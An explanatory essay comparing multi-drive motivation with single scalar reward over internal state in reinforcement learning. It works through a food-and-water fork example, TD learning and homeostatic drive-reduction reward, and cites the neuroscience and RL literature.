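# Is motivation by several drives formally just scalar reward with internal state?

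## What are a drive, an outcome vector and a scalar reward?

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent (an animal, a robot, a program) can learn what to do from the rewards that follow its actions. In the standard theory, the agent receives a single number as its reward at each moment and tries to make the total over time as large as possible. Animals look more complicated. A rat that ignored a water bottle an hour ago will go straight to it once it is thirsty. Psychologists have long explained such behaviour by several drives, such as hunger and thirst, that rise and fall with the condition of the body.

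Theorists can add drives to reinforcement learning in two obvious ways. They can treat the body's condition as part of the agent's state and keep a single reward, or they can give the agent a separate prediction for each kind of thing it might need. Comparing the two requires a few definitions and a small example.

### A fork with food on the left and water on the right

An animal stands at a fork in a path. The left arm leads to food and the right arm to water. On each trial, the animal walks to the end of one arm and eats or drinks one unit. The experimenter then returns it to the fork.

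The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has four parts. The states are the situations the agent can be in, here the fork, the food arm and the water arm. The actions are the agent's choices, which are left and right at the fork; in the arms there is nothing to choose. The transitions give the probability of each next state after each action, and in the fork world they are all certain. The reward is a number that the agent receives at each step.

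States are "Markov" if the current state and action determine the probabilities of everything that comes next, so that knowing more about the past would not help to predict it. If the experimenter refilled the food arm only on every second visit, "at the fork" would no longer be enough to describe the state. We would have to split it into "at the fork, food arm full" and "at the fork, food arm empty".

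The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number rather than a list. The definition doesn't limit what that number can stand for. A well-known conjecture, the reward hypothesis, holds that every goal comes down to maximizing such a number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) aims to make this conjecture precise.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each one. To say how good a policy is, one has to add up rewards that arrive at different times, and the usual sum counts later rewards for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 if it comes now, 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. The value of a state x is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from x onward while it follows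 its policy:

V(x) = E[ r(x) + γ r(x′) + γ² r(x″) + … ]

Here r(x) is the reward in state x, x′ and x″ are the states one and two steps later, and E is the average over any randomness. The value function is the list of these values, one for every state.

Suppose food counts for 1, water counts for 0, and the animal always turns left. The food arm has value 1, and the fork has value 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, even though there is nothing to eat there. If the experimenter stocked the food arm on only four trials in five, the two values would drop to 0.8 and 0.72. If the animal always turned right, the fork would have value 0, because values depend on what the agent will do as well as on where it is. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. Here the optimal policy is to turn left.

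### Learning values from experience

An animal new to the fork has none of these values and has to learn them. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is the standard method. After each step the agent compares what it expected from the state it has just left with what it now has better grounds to expect: the reward it got there, plus the discounted value of the state it has moved to. The gap is the prediction error, δ:

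δ = r(x) + γ V(x′) − V(x)

The agent then shifts its old estimate by a fraction of δ. That fraction is the learning rate, α.

Suppose the left-turning animal has already learned that the food arm is worth 1, but still values the fork at only 0.5. When it turns left, it gets no reward at the fork itself, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the fork rises by 0.04, to 0.54. On the next trial the error is 0.36 and the estimate rises to 0.576. The steps shrink as the estimate nears 0.9, where the error is zero and learning stops. The animal makes each correction before it eats on that trial, using the value it already expects from the arm.

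An agent that has to choose between turning left and turning right needs a value for each. It learns both values by the same kind of rule and usually takes the turn with the higher one, but it sometimes explores the other turn so that it learns about both arms.

Neuroscientists appear to have found prediction errors in the brain. *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024) starts from the dominant theory that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, signal the prediction error. On this theory, the signal adjusts connections from the cortex to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, and the animal thereby learns how much reward to expect in each situation.

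TD learning is an example of model-free learning. A model-free agent stores values and acts on them but doesn't record which action leads to which state. If someone empties the food arm, the agent has to walk there, possibly many times, before its values reflect the change.

A model-based agent learns which state follows each action and what it will find there, and it uses this knowledge to work out values when it has to decide. If it sees someone empty the food arm, it can change its turn at the fork on the next trial.

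### Needs, set points and drives

We have not yet said where the reward comes from. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) point out that in the standard theory the model's designer decides beforehand what is rewarding. This is reasonable for a chess program but less satisfying for a rat, because we want to know why food is rewarding to the rat and why it is more rewarding before a meal than after.

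A body has to keep certain quantities, such as glucose, temperature and the concentration of the blood plasma, within narrow bounds. This process is called homeostasis, and the ideal level of each quantity is its set point. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, write the condition of the body as a list of numbers, one for each regulated quantity. A second list gives the set point of each quantity.

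A need is a departure from the set point. Yoshida and colleagues trace the idea of a drive to the psychologist Clark Hull, and describe a drive as the process that links a need to the motivation to do something about it. The word has more than one technical use. Keramati and Gutkin use it for a single number, the overall distance of an animal's body from the set point, and build their reward from that number. Millidge and colleagues have a separate drive for each kind of outcome, so hunger is one number and thirst is another. Talking about several drives only makes sense in Millidge and colleagues' usage.

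The animal's external state, x, is where it is or what it sees, such as being at the fork or in the food arm. Its internal state, h, is the condition of its body, such as how much food and water it has in reserve. "Internal" here means inside the body but outside the part of the animal that learns and decides. An animal can't raise its blood sugar just by deciding to, just as it can't move the food to the other arm that way. Yoshida and colleagues warn against reading too much into the words "internal" and "external", because the boundary between an agent and its environment is often hard to draw.

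### Outcomes as lists, and what need does to them

An outcome vector lists how much of each kind of outcome an event delivers. If the first number is food and the second is water, the food arm delivers (1, 0), the water arm delivers (0, 1), and the fork delivers (0, 0). A slice of melon might be (0.3, 0.7). The vector records only amounts, so the food arm delivers (1, 0) whether the animal is starving or has just eaten.

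The drive weights represent need. Each kind of outcome has a weight, which multiplies the amount of that outcome. Millidge and colleagues mostly assume the animal knows the weights, but they suggest a brain could compute each one simply, by making it proportional to the set point minus the current level.

Suppose the ideal reserve is 10 units of food and 10 of water, and the animal at the fork has 7 of food and 9 of water. Its drive weights are then 3 for food and 1 for water. Multiplying each outcome by its weight and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 3 for the food arm, 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for the water arm, and 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 for the slice of melon. If the animal has 9 units of food and 7 of water the next day, the weights swap and so do the figures for the two arms, although the outcome vectors are the same.

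Turning a list into one number like this is called scalarization. The weighted sum is the simplest way to do it, and it already allows for outcomes that an animal wants at one time and avoids at another. An animal with 11 units of food has a weight of −1 for food, so another meal counts against the food arm. Millidge and colleagues use the example of salt, whose weight is negative while the body has more than enough and becomes positive when the body runs short.

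To keep the arithmetic simple, the drive weights in the fork world stay fixed from the start of a trial until the animal eats or drinks, and food and water have the same discount factor, 0.9.

### Two ways to build the animal

Both designs are model-free and learn by TD. They differ in what counts as a state, what they predict, and where need enters the computation.

The combined-state agent's state is the pair (x, h), its place and its bodily condition. "At the fork with 7 units of food and 9 of water" and "at the fork with 9 units of food and 7 of water" are therefore different states. At each step the agent receives one number, the weighted sum just described, and it learns one value for each combination of place and bodily condition. Millidge and colleagues discuss this design as an alternative to their own. Keramati and Gutkin's model also learns over internal and external states together,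 but it computes the reward differently.

The component-value agent's state is only its location, x, and does not include the condition of its body. At each step it receives the whole outcome vector. It learns a separate component value for each kind of outcome, such as the discounted amount of food or water it expects from then on, and each component value has its own prediction error. These predictions do not depend on need. To choose an action, the agent multiplies each component value by its current drive weight and adds the results. This is the basic version of the model that Millidge and colleagues call Reward Bases.

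The two agents learn different things from one trip down the left arm. Suppose both start with all their values at zero and a learning rate of 0.1, and the drive weights are 3 for food and 1 for water. The agent reaches the food arm and eats, which ends the trial, so there is no future reward to add. The combined-state agent receives a reward of 3 and raises its entry for "in the food arm, with 7 units of food and 9 of water" from 0 to 0.3. Its entries for the food arm in every other bodily state don't change. The component-value agent receives (1, 0). It raises its food prediction for the food arm from 0 to 0.1 and leaves its water prediction for that arm at zero. It doesn't record how hungry or thirsty it was.

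The two agents also choose differently. At the fork after many trials, the combined-state agent looks up the values it has stored for turning left and right in its present place and condition, and takes the turn with the larger value. The component-value agent has learned to expect 0.9 units of food and no water if it turns left, and 0.9 units of water and no food if it turns right. It multiplies these amounts by its weights, 3 for food and 1 for water, and gets 2.7 for left and 0.9 for right, so it goes left.

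We now have two accounts of the same animal at the same fork. In the first, a single learner whose state includes hunger and thirst maximizes one number. In the second, the animal predicts food and water separately and weights the predictions by its needs whenever it chooses. Do these accounts describe the same thing?

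## How does adding hunger and thirst to the state turn many drives into one reward?

As far as rewards go, motivation by several drives and scalar reward with internal state describe the same thing. We can prove this briefly by taking an animal with several drives and constructing an ordinary Markov decision process that has a single reward and the same goal.

### The construction

Suppose the animal takes action a in external state x, with internal state h. Write o(x, a) for the outcome vector it receives and w(h) for its list of drive weights. If food and water are the only outcomes, w(h) is the pair (hunger, thirst). The reward is the weighted sum from the fork, now written for any state and action:

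R(x, h, a) = w(h) · o(x, a) = hunger × food + thirst × water

The dot is shorthand for the weighted sum. An animal with twenty needs would have twenty terms in the sum, but the total would still be one number.

That number depends only on the animal's place, its bodily condition and its action. If we treat place and condition together as the state, R depends only on the state and the action, which is all a Markov decision process requires of a reward. The actions and the discount factor stay the same, but the transitions must now give the probability of each next pair (x′, h′) of place and bodily condition.

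This also works when outcomes are uncertain. If the experimenter stocks the food arm on four trials in five, we replace 1 unit of food with the average amount, 0.8 units, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

The general theory of optimal policies now applies. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) recall its central result, that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in the same state, and a stationary policy doesn't change over time. Such a policy can be found by dynamic programming, a family of methods for computing values from a known model. So an animal whose tastes seem to change from hour to hour can behave optimally under a fixed rule, because its changing hunger and thirst are inputs to that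 rule.

### The fork in numbers

At the fork, the drive weights were the shortfalls in the animal's reserves, such as 3 for food and 1 for water. We can divide them by 10, the size of a full reserve, so that 0 means no need and 1 means an empty reserve. An animal with 2 units of food and 7 of water then has a hunger of 0.8 and a thirst of 0.3.

We can also count the walk down an arm and the meal at the end as a single action. Turning left at the fork then delivers (1, 0) and turning right delivers (0, 1). The last column of the table gives the reward for turning right if the experimenter replaces the water with the slice of melon, which delivers (0.3, 0.7).

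| Hunger | Thirst | Left: food | Right: water | Right: melon instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |

For the animal in the top row, the melon is worth 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.45. The animal in the bottom row has eaten past its set point, so more food lowers the value of the left arm.

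The same unit of food earns four different rewards in the "Left" column, so turning left has no single reward if the state is just "at the fork". Adding hunger and thirst to the state determines the reward. At the fork with hunger 0.8 and thirst 0.3, for example, the reward for turning left is 0.8.

The construction also covers many trials. Suppose each unit of food lowers hunger by 0.1, each unit of water lowers thirst by 0.1, and the body uses up nothing between trials. The animal starts with hunger 0.8 and thirst 0.3, and its rule is to turn toward the greater need, or left if the two are equal. It turns left six times, until its hunger is 0.2, then turns right on the seventh trial and alternates from then on. The animal follows one rule throughout, although someone who recorded only the turns would conclude that it changed its mind on the seventh trial. The rule is also optimal. Each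 visit to an arm makes the next visit to that arm less rewarding, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, so the animal can't do better than take the larger reward each time.

The weighted sum makes the animal switch only because the weights depend on h, which is part of the state. If we had frozen the weights at 0.8 and 0.3, the best policy would have been to always turn left.

### What the construction assumes

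The weights have to be a function of the internal state. Suppose the animal valued food more in autumn than in spring, even with the same reserves. The same place, reserves and action would earn different rewards in the two seasons, so R would no longer be a function of the combined state and the action. The modeler could fix this by adding the season to the state. Because a modeler can always add another variable, such a failure counts only against a particular choice of h, not against the construction in general. This makes the argument very hard to refute, which is also a reason not to read too much into it.

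The combined-state agent doesn't have to know the function that produces its reward. Bowling and colleagues point out that a "received" reward could be a number the agent can work out from its own observations or one that an outside observer supplies. Either works for this agent. As long as it can sense its hunger and thirst and receives a reward of 0.8, it doesn't need to know how that number was calculated. The component-value agent can't choose without knowing the weights.

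The current place, internal state and action must also determine the probabilities of the next internal state, though the change itself can be random. Blood sugar alone might not meet this requirement. If a meal takes three trials to digest and reach the blood, an animal that has just eaten and one that hasn't might have the same blood sugar now but different blood sugar three trials later. In that case, h would also have to include the contents of the stomach.

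Finally, the construction assumes that the animal aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of these weighted outcomes, with the same discount factor for food and water. Not every aim has this form, and Bowling and colleagues give five axioms that preferences must satisfy for a reward of this general kind to represent them.

### If the learner can't sense its own hunger

The standard theory also assumes that the learner observes the state. Abel and colleagues contrast the ordinary Markov decision process with the partially observable kind, in which the agent gets only an observation and the state may stay hidden. An animal that could see the fork but could not sense its own hunger or thirst would face a partially observable problem.

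Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin before each trial and sets the animal's hunger to 0.8 and thirst to 0.3 on heads, and the reverse on tails. An animal that can sense its condition turns left on heads and right on tails, and earns 0.8 every time. An animal that can't sense it earns 0.8 on about half the trials and 0.3 on the rest, whichever way it turns, for an average of 0.55.

TD learning doesn't help the second animal. Suppose it has learned that turning left is worth 0.55. If the coin lands heads and it goes left, it gets 0.8, the prediction error is +0.25, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate rises to 0.575. If the next toss is tails and it goes left again, it gets 0.3, the error is −0.275, and the estimate falls to 0.5475. The errors never disappear, and to this learner the reward in the food arm seems to vary at random.

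Memory can partly make up for this. If the experimenter kept the animal in the same condition for ten trials at a time, a reward of 0.8 for turning left would be good evidence that the animal was hungry and would probably still be hungry on the next trial. An animal that remembered its last turn and reward could then choose well on most trials. Memory doesn't help if a new toss decides the condition before every trial.

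In all these cases R still exists, and a physiologist with a blood sample could compute it. But the animal is no longer guaranteed that some fixed rule based on what it observes will do as well as any other. Separate predictions don't solve this problem either. A component-value agent would correctly learn that left brings one unit of food, however the coin landed, but without its drive weights it couldn't tell whether it needed food.

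Real animals probably have partial knowledge of their needs. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, describe several signals for salt alone: taste receptors, internal signals linked to ingestion, and detectors that track the concentration of the blood. None of these measures the need for salt directly, so a realistic learner would have to estimate h from partial evidence.

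### Is the body part of the agent?

Hunger can be part of the state, along with the layout of the paths, even though it belongs to the animal. By the usual convention in reinforcement learning, the agent is only the part of the animal that learns and decides, and the rest of the body, even the muscles and sense organs, counts as environment. Engineers treat a robot's battery the same way, including its charge in the state although the battery is inside the robot.

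The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge. An animal could know exactly how a meal will affect its hunger and still be unable to lower its hunger without eating.

The convention makes the construction legitimate, but it also places the calculation of the reward outside the agent, which an anatomist might want to leave open. The reason for this placement is that an agent that could set its own reward would have no task. In the combined-state design, then, the weighing of food against water happens outside the agent, before any learning, whereas in the component-value design the agent does the weighing when it chooses. Both calculations could take place in the same brain. The convention determines only how we label them in the model and gives no evidence about which one the brain carries out.

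### Sutton, Silver and Byrnes

The broadest version of the argument is the reward hypothesis, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. Bowling and colleagues quote it as covering "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, an essay that takes the other side, reports that Sutton told its authors after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". This is an opponent's account of a conversation, but it fits the hypothesis.

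Sutton's hypothesis covers every goal, including those that nobody has expressed as a sum of weighted outcomes. The construction starts from a goal already in that form and rewrites it with one number per step, so its success at the fork is very weak evidence for the hypothesis. Abel and colleagues include the hypothesis among their "dogmas", but add that it hardly deserves the name because its original purpose was to organize thinking about goals.

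Sutton also co-wrote *Reward is Enough* (2021) with David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. They argue that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximization of reward. In a passage that Vamplew and colleagues quote, they write that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also argue that a method for the general problem of maximizing one cumulative reward will solve the special cases too, whereas a method built for a special case such as multi-objective learning usually won't generalize.

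Vamplew and colleagues accept that a linear weighting turns several rewards into one, though they think it restricts which solutions an agent can find. They reject the point about generality, arguing that scalar reward is a special case of the theory of lists because a single reward is a list with one entry. Both sides are right about the mathematics, since any list also becomes a single number once we have the weights. Generality is therefore not a good way to decide between the two theories.

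Their biological argument is more relevant to the fork. An animal, they write, has to satisfy hunger, thirst, the avoidance of pain and other drives, and different systems dominate at different times. To predict its behavior, we need to know its bodily state and the objectives that arise from it. This seems correct, but it is poor evidence against a single reward, because if the animal's objectives are a function of its state, then the w(h) that the construction requires exists. Their further point, that pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days, is harder to reconcile with a single reward if it means that the two drives have different discount rates.

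In *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control*, Steven Byrnes (2021) starts with a reward that is a sum of parts and proposes to split it. The agent uses TD learning to learn a separate value for each part, then adds up the values to compare options and adds up the prediction errors to adjust its policy. He writes that this makes "no input-output difference whatsoever". He presents the post as brainstorming, but the algebra supports this claim, because in TD learning the prediction errors for the parts add up to the prediction error for the whole. He still recommends the split, because it makes the agent easier to inspect and adjust.

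Byrnes makes this remark about a plain sum, before he lets the weights vary. Hunger and thirst vary, so we can't simply apply it to the animal at the fork.

### Rewards are not yet values, learning or brains

The claim about rewards follows from its assumptions, so no experiment on rats could confirm or refute it. People who say that separate drives add nothing often mean stronger claims, which need their own arguments.

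The two designs assign the same values for a single trial but can differ over two meals in a row. In a single trial, the component-value agent expects one unit of food on the left and multiplies it by its hunger, 0.8, which gives the figure in the table. With two meals, the first lowers hunger to 0.7, so the rewards are 0.8 and then 0.7. An agent that multiplies all its expected food by its present hunger counts both meals at 0.8.

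The two designs may not learn equally well. The theorem about optimal policies guarantees that a best rule exists, but it doesn't show how many trials an animal would need to find it. If we measure hunger and thirst in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1, the combined-state agent has 121 versions of the fork, while the component-value agent has one.

*Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan, 2001) describes the usual view in the field, on which motivation is simply the prediction of future reward and actions compete on how much reward is predicted from the states they lead to. Dayan argues from animal experiments that this view is incomplete, since an animal often has to decide whether a single response is worth making at all. A modeler could add "do nothing" to the list of actions and define a reward for it. That would describe the choice correctly, but it would not tell us how the animal makes it.

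The construction doesn't determine which single number the animal maximizes, because any formula that gives one expected number for each combined state and action would work as well as the weighted sum. Keramati and Gutkin's reward, which they compute from the distance between the body and its set point, also meets that condition.

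## Should the single reward be the outcome weighted by need, or the fall in need?

Need-weighted reward is the amount of an outcome an animal gets, multiplied by how much the animal needs it. The reward could instead be how much closer the animal gets to its set point. The construction works with either reward, and the two are similar in size for a small meal. But they are different goals, and an agent that can foresee its own hunger will act differently under each.

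### Measuring the fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin call the second approach homeostatic reinforcement learning. They first set it out in 2011, in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation*. It starts from their drive function, D, the body's overall distance from its set point:

D(h) = ( |h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + … )^(1/m)

Here h₁ is the level of the first regulated quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are numbers that the modeler chooses. With n = m = 2, D is the ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance. The drive-reduction reward for a step that takes the body from h to h′ is

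r = D(h) − D(h′)

The reward is positive if the body ends the step closer to its set point and negative if it ends further away.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its Euclidean distance from the set point is √(9 + 16) = 5. The table shows what four outcomes are worth to it.

| Outcome | Shortfalls afterwards (food, water) | D afterwards | Fall in D | Weighted sum |
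|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 food | 2, 4 | 4.472 | 0.528 | 0.6 |
| 1 water | 3, 3 | 4.243 | 0.757 | 0.8 |
| 1 food and 1 water | 2, 3 | 3.606 | 1.394 | 1.4 |
| 6 food | −3, 4 | 5 | 0 | 3.6 |

The last column uses drive weights of 0.6 for food and 0.8 for water. These are the slopes of D, the rates at which the distance shrinks as the animal takes in a little food or water. For Euclidean distance, each slope is the shortfall divided by the total distance, here 3/5 and 4/5. A small outcome lowers D by roughly its amount times the slope, so a weighted sum is the first-order approximation to drive reduction. Keramati and Gutkin use this result to explain older models in which reward is deprivation times the size of the outcome. If D were half the squared distance, the slopes would be the shortfalls themselves, 3 and 4, which were the weights in the fork world.

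The approximation is good in the first three rows, but it misses an interaction. Food and water together are worth 1.394, which is more than 1.285, the sum of their separate values. After a drink, the food shortfall makes up a larger share of the remaining distance, so a unit of food is worth 0.637 instead of 0.528. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to cake and coffee, each of which is better with the other. Conversely, if the animal were 8 units short of water instead of 4, a unit of food would be worth only 0.298.

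In the last row, six units of food take the animal from 3 units short to 3 units over. It is no closer to its set point, so the reward based on the fall in need is zero, while the weighted sum is still 3.6. A larger meal would make the first reward negative. Keramati and Gutkin therefore predict that the value of a meal rises and then falls with its size, whereas with a fixed weight it rises in a straight line. They offer this difference as a way to find out which reward the brain uses.

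How food and water interact depends on D. With half the squared distance, food is worth 2.5, water 3.5 and the two together 6, which is their sum, so they don't interact. With Euclidean distance, food is no more valuable to a hungrier animal if the animal is short only of food. Each unit is worth 1 whether the animal is 2 units short or 20. Keramati and Gutkin's formula makes food more valuable to a hungrier animal and less valuable to a thirstier one in every case only if n is greater than m and m is greater than 1.

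### Maximizing this reward minimizes need

Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem is that an agent that maximizes discounted drive-reduction reward also minimizes its discounted total drive. The proof takes two lines. Write D₀ for the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. The discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once as a loss and once, a step later and multiplied by γ, as a gain. Collecting the terms gives

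D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, and 1 − γ is positive when γ is below 1. So the agent can increase the total only by reducing the sum in the second bracket, which is the discounted drive.

The published proof covers paths that end at the set point, where the drive is zero. The same algebra works for a path that never ends, as long as the drive stays bounded. If we stop counting at a point where the drive is not zero, the total is the same as if the body stayed at that level of need forever.

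We can check the theorem on the animal that is short of 3 units of food and 4 of water, and that will get one unit of each on successive steps. Drinking first earns 0.757 + 0.9 × 0.637 = 1.331, and eating first earns 0.528 + 0.9 × 0.867 = 1.308. The animal should drink first because that brings it closer to its set point sooner.

Without discounting (γ = 1), both orders earn 1.394, because the intermediate terms cancel and only the first and last drives remain. An animal that nearly starved on the way would score the same as one that ate steadily, provided they started and finished in the same condition. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals need to discount future rewards to keep their bodies stable. This is correct for an agent with this reward, but it seems to me a weaker explanation of why animals discount than they suggest, because an agent that received a penalty equal to D at every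 step of a finite life would look after its body without discounting.

### The part of the reward that does the work

We can split the drive-reduction reward into two pieces:

D(h) − D(h′) = [ D(h) − γD(h′) ] − (1 − γ)D(h′)

The expression in square brackets has a form known in reinforcement learning as potential-based shaping. Shaping means adding bonuses to a reward to guide a learner toward good behavior. It can go wrong, typically when the learner finds a loop that lets it collect the bonus repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that a bonus is safe if it equals γ times the "potential" of the new state minus the potential of the old one, where the potential can be any function of the state. Here the potential is −D.

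Adding such a bonus to another reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because its discounted total is (D₀ − γD₁) + γ(D₁ − γD₂) + … = D₀ whatever the agent does. If the bonus were the whole reward, every policy would be equally good, and an animal rewarded only by D(h) − γD(h′) would have no reason to eat.

The motivation in Keramati and Gutkin's reward therefore comes entirely from the second part, a penalty of (1 − γ)D(h′) for being in need. With γ = 0.9, the penalty at each step is a tenth of the drive. Rewarding an animal for reducing its need gives it the same goal as penalizing it for being in need.

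Learning can still start differently under the two rewards. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with a potential-based shaping bonus makes the same updates as a learner without the bonus whose initial values are set from the potential. A drive-reduction learner whose values start at zero therefore behaves like a learner that receives only the penalty for need but starts with lower values for states of greater need.

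Ng and colleagues also show that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. Beyond such scaling and adding a potential-based term, we can't guarantee that a change to the reward preserves the best policy without knowing more about the environment. Need-weighted reward and drive reduction differ by more than these two changes, and in some environments the difference matters a great deal.

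### An agent that makes itself hungry

The problem did not appear at the fork because the body used up nothing between trials, so need never grew. Suppose instead that need rises by 1 on every step without food and falls by 1 on every step with it. The animal starts with a need of 1 and will eat on one of the next two steps, and γ is 0.9.

| Plan | Need | Need-weighted reward | Drive-reduction reward |
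|---|---|---|---|
| Eat, then go without | 1 → 0 → 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Go without, then eat | 1 → 2 → 1 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1 |

Both plans include one meal and leave the animal with a need of 1. Under need-weighted reward, the animal gets more by waiting, because going hungry carries no penalty and doubles the reward for the meal. Under drive reduction, an animal that waits loses as much reward on the hungry step as it later gains by eating, so it eats now.

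Over a long life, the need-weighted agent lets its need grow much larger. Delaying a meal by one step increases the meal's discounted reward whenever 0.9 × (need + 1) is greater than need, which is true until need reaches 9. Even with food available at every step, the agent's best policy is to fast until its need is 9 and then eat on every second step, so that its need never again falls below 8. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, would wait until its need was 99. The drive-reduction agent eats at once and stays within 1 unit of its set point.

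An agent can fall into this trap only if it foresees changes in its own needs. The combined-state agent can learn to foresee them. The component-value agent weights a later meal by its present hunger, so it values a later meal less than an immediate one and eats now.

The trouble comes mainly from the outcome vector leaving out what the body uses up, not from the first-order approximation. If we keep the weights but apply them to the whole change in need, the hungry step gives a reward of −(1 × 1) = −1, and waiting gives −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 in total. Eating now still gives 1, so the animal eats now.

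Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) used a similar incentive in *Neural Networks With Motivation*, where they trained agents in a grid of four rooms that offered water, food, sleep and play. On entering a room, an agent received a reward equal to its current need for what was there. That need then reset to zero, while the other needs grew by 1 per step up to a cap. With a high cap, an agent that stayed in one room averaged a reward of 1/2 per step, one that hopped between two rooms averaged 1, and one that toured all four, spending three steps in each, averaged 10/3. Much of the tour's reward came from needs that had built up for nine steps.

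The researchers trained 41 networks with different caps, and those with high caps learned the tour. The tour is the only one of the three strategies that serves all four needs, so learning it isn't clear evidence of self-starvation. Delays are more suspicious, because waiting lets the need for the next room grow, which need-weighted reward encourages. For caps between about 1.7 and 3, the networks hopped between two rooms but waited an extra step in one of them. A network that received the cap as an input added delays to the tour when given a cap of 15, higher than any in its training.

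A drive-reduction learner tends to avoid extreme need. Keramati and Gutkin started a simulated agent 30 units from its set point and let it move one unit in either direction on each trial. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units away. It began by moving at random, but each step outward was punished, which made further outward steps less likely, so it learned to avoid dangerous states without having visited them.

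### What drive reduction explains in animals

Several ordinary findings fit a suitably curved D. Rats press a lever more times for a larger meal and when they are hungrier. Thirst weakens their responses for food, and hunger weakens their responses for water. The theory also predicts risk aversion. For the animal short of 3 units of food and 4 of water, one certain unit of food is worth 0.528, while an even chance of two units or none is worth 0.438 on average. These results are only moderate evidence for the theory, because Keramati and Gutkin chose the range of m and n to produce them.

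Anticipation is a harder test, because an animal that acts before it has any need can't be responding to a present shortfall. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham in which rats were given a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal, evidently because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

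Drive reduction can explain why an animal prepares for a disturbance, but only if the drive D makes one large deviation sufficiently worse than two small ones. Suppose an animal at its ideal temperature learns from a cue that its temperature will drop by 2 degrees for the next step only. If it does nothing, it will be 2 degrees too cold on that step. If it shivers now, it will be 1 degree too warm and then 1 degree too cold. With a discount factor of 0.9 and D as squared distance from the ideal, the discounted sum of D is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for doing nothing and 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 for shivering, so it should shiver. If D is plain distance, the sums are 1.8 and 1.9, so it should do nothing.

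Experiments on feeding by tube pose a more serious objection. In a study by McFarland, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. When a new key delivered water to the mouth, they switched to it and pecked more slowly as their thirst passed. They never switched to it when it delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. The water reduced their need in both cases but was rewarding only by mouth.

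Keramati and Gutkin reply that the animal's reward depends on how much it expects an outcome to reduce its need, which it judges from taste and other sensations in the mouth. The actual change in the body happens later and determines when the animal is full. Their account also explains why dopamine neurons respond to food before the animal has digested it, and why saccharin, which has no calories, is rewarding.

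Under this reply, the equivalence theorem holds only if the animal's estimates are right on average. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for each portion. This bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so the agent can collect it repeatedly and overeat. If D is squared distance and each portion adds K units to the body, the agent behaves as if its set point had moved up by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 4 on a portion of 1 unit makes the agent defend a level that is 2 units too high.

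### Homeostatic models since 2024

The original theory left the body unchanged while the agent was inactive. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) let the internal state drift at all times, so even a resting agent moves away from its set point. Their agent can walk, run, eat and sleep in a space with two resources, and it is subject to both muscle fatigue and lack of sleep. It minimizes discounted drive directly instead of collecting a reward for each reduction. They also criticize an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto, in which the priority of each drive was supplied from outside. Their own agent learns its priorities from the state of its body.

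Other recent work tests whether drive reduction produces realistic diets. An insect with only one unbalanced food must eat too much of one nutrient or too little of another, and biologists have described several rules by which animals compromise. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints to find food in an enclosure. Its reward was the fall in the squared distance between its levels of two nutrients and a set point, minus small penalties for effort and bad posture.

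Simulated animals with the same reward but different metabolisms reproduced three rules known from locusts. One group came as close as possible to the ideal intake of both nutrients together. Another ate until the excess of one nutrient equaled the shortage of the other, and a third regulated one nutrient and ignored the other. The third result is the least surprising, because the researchers built those animals so that the ignored nutrient never changed.

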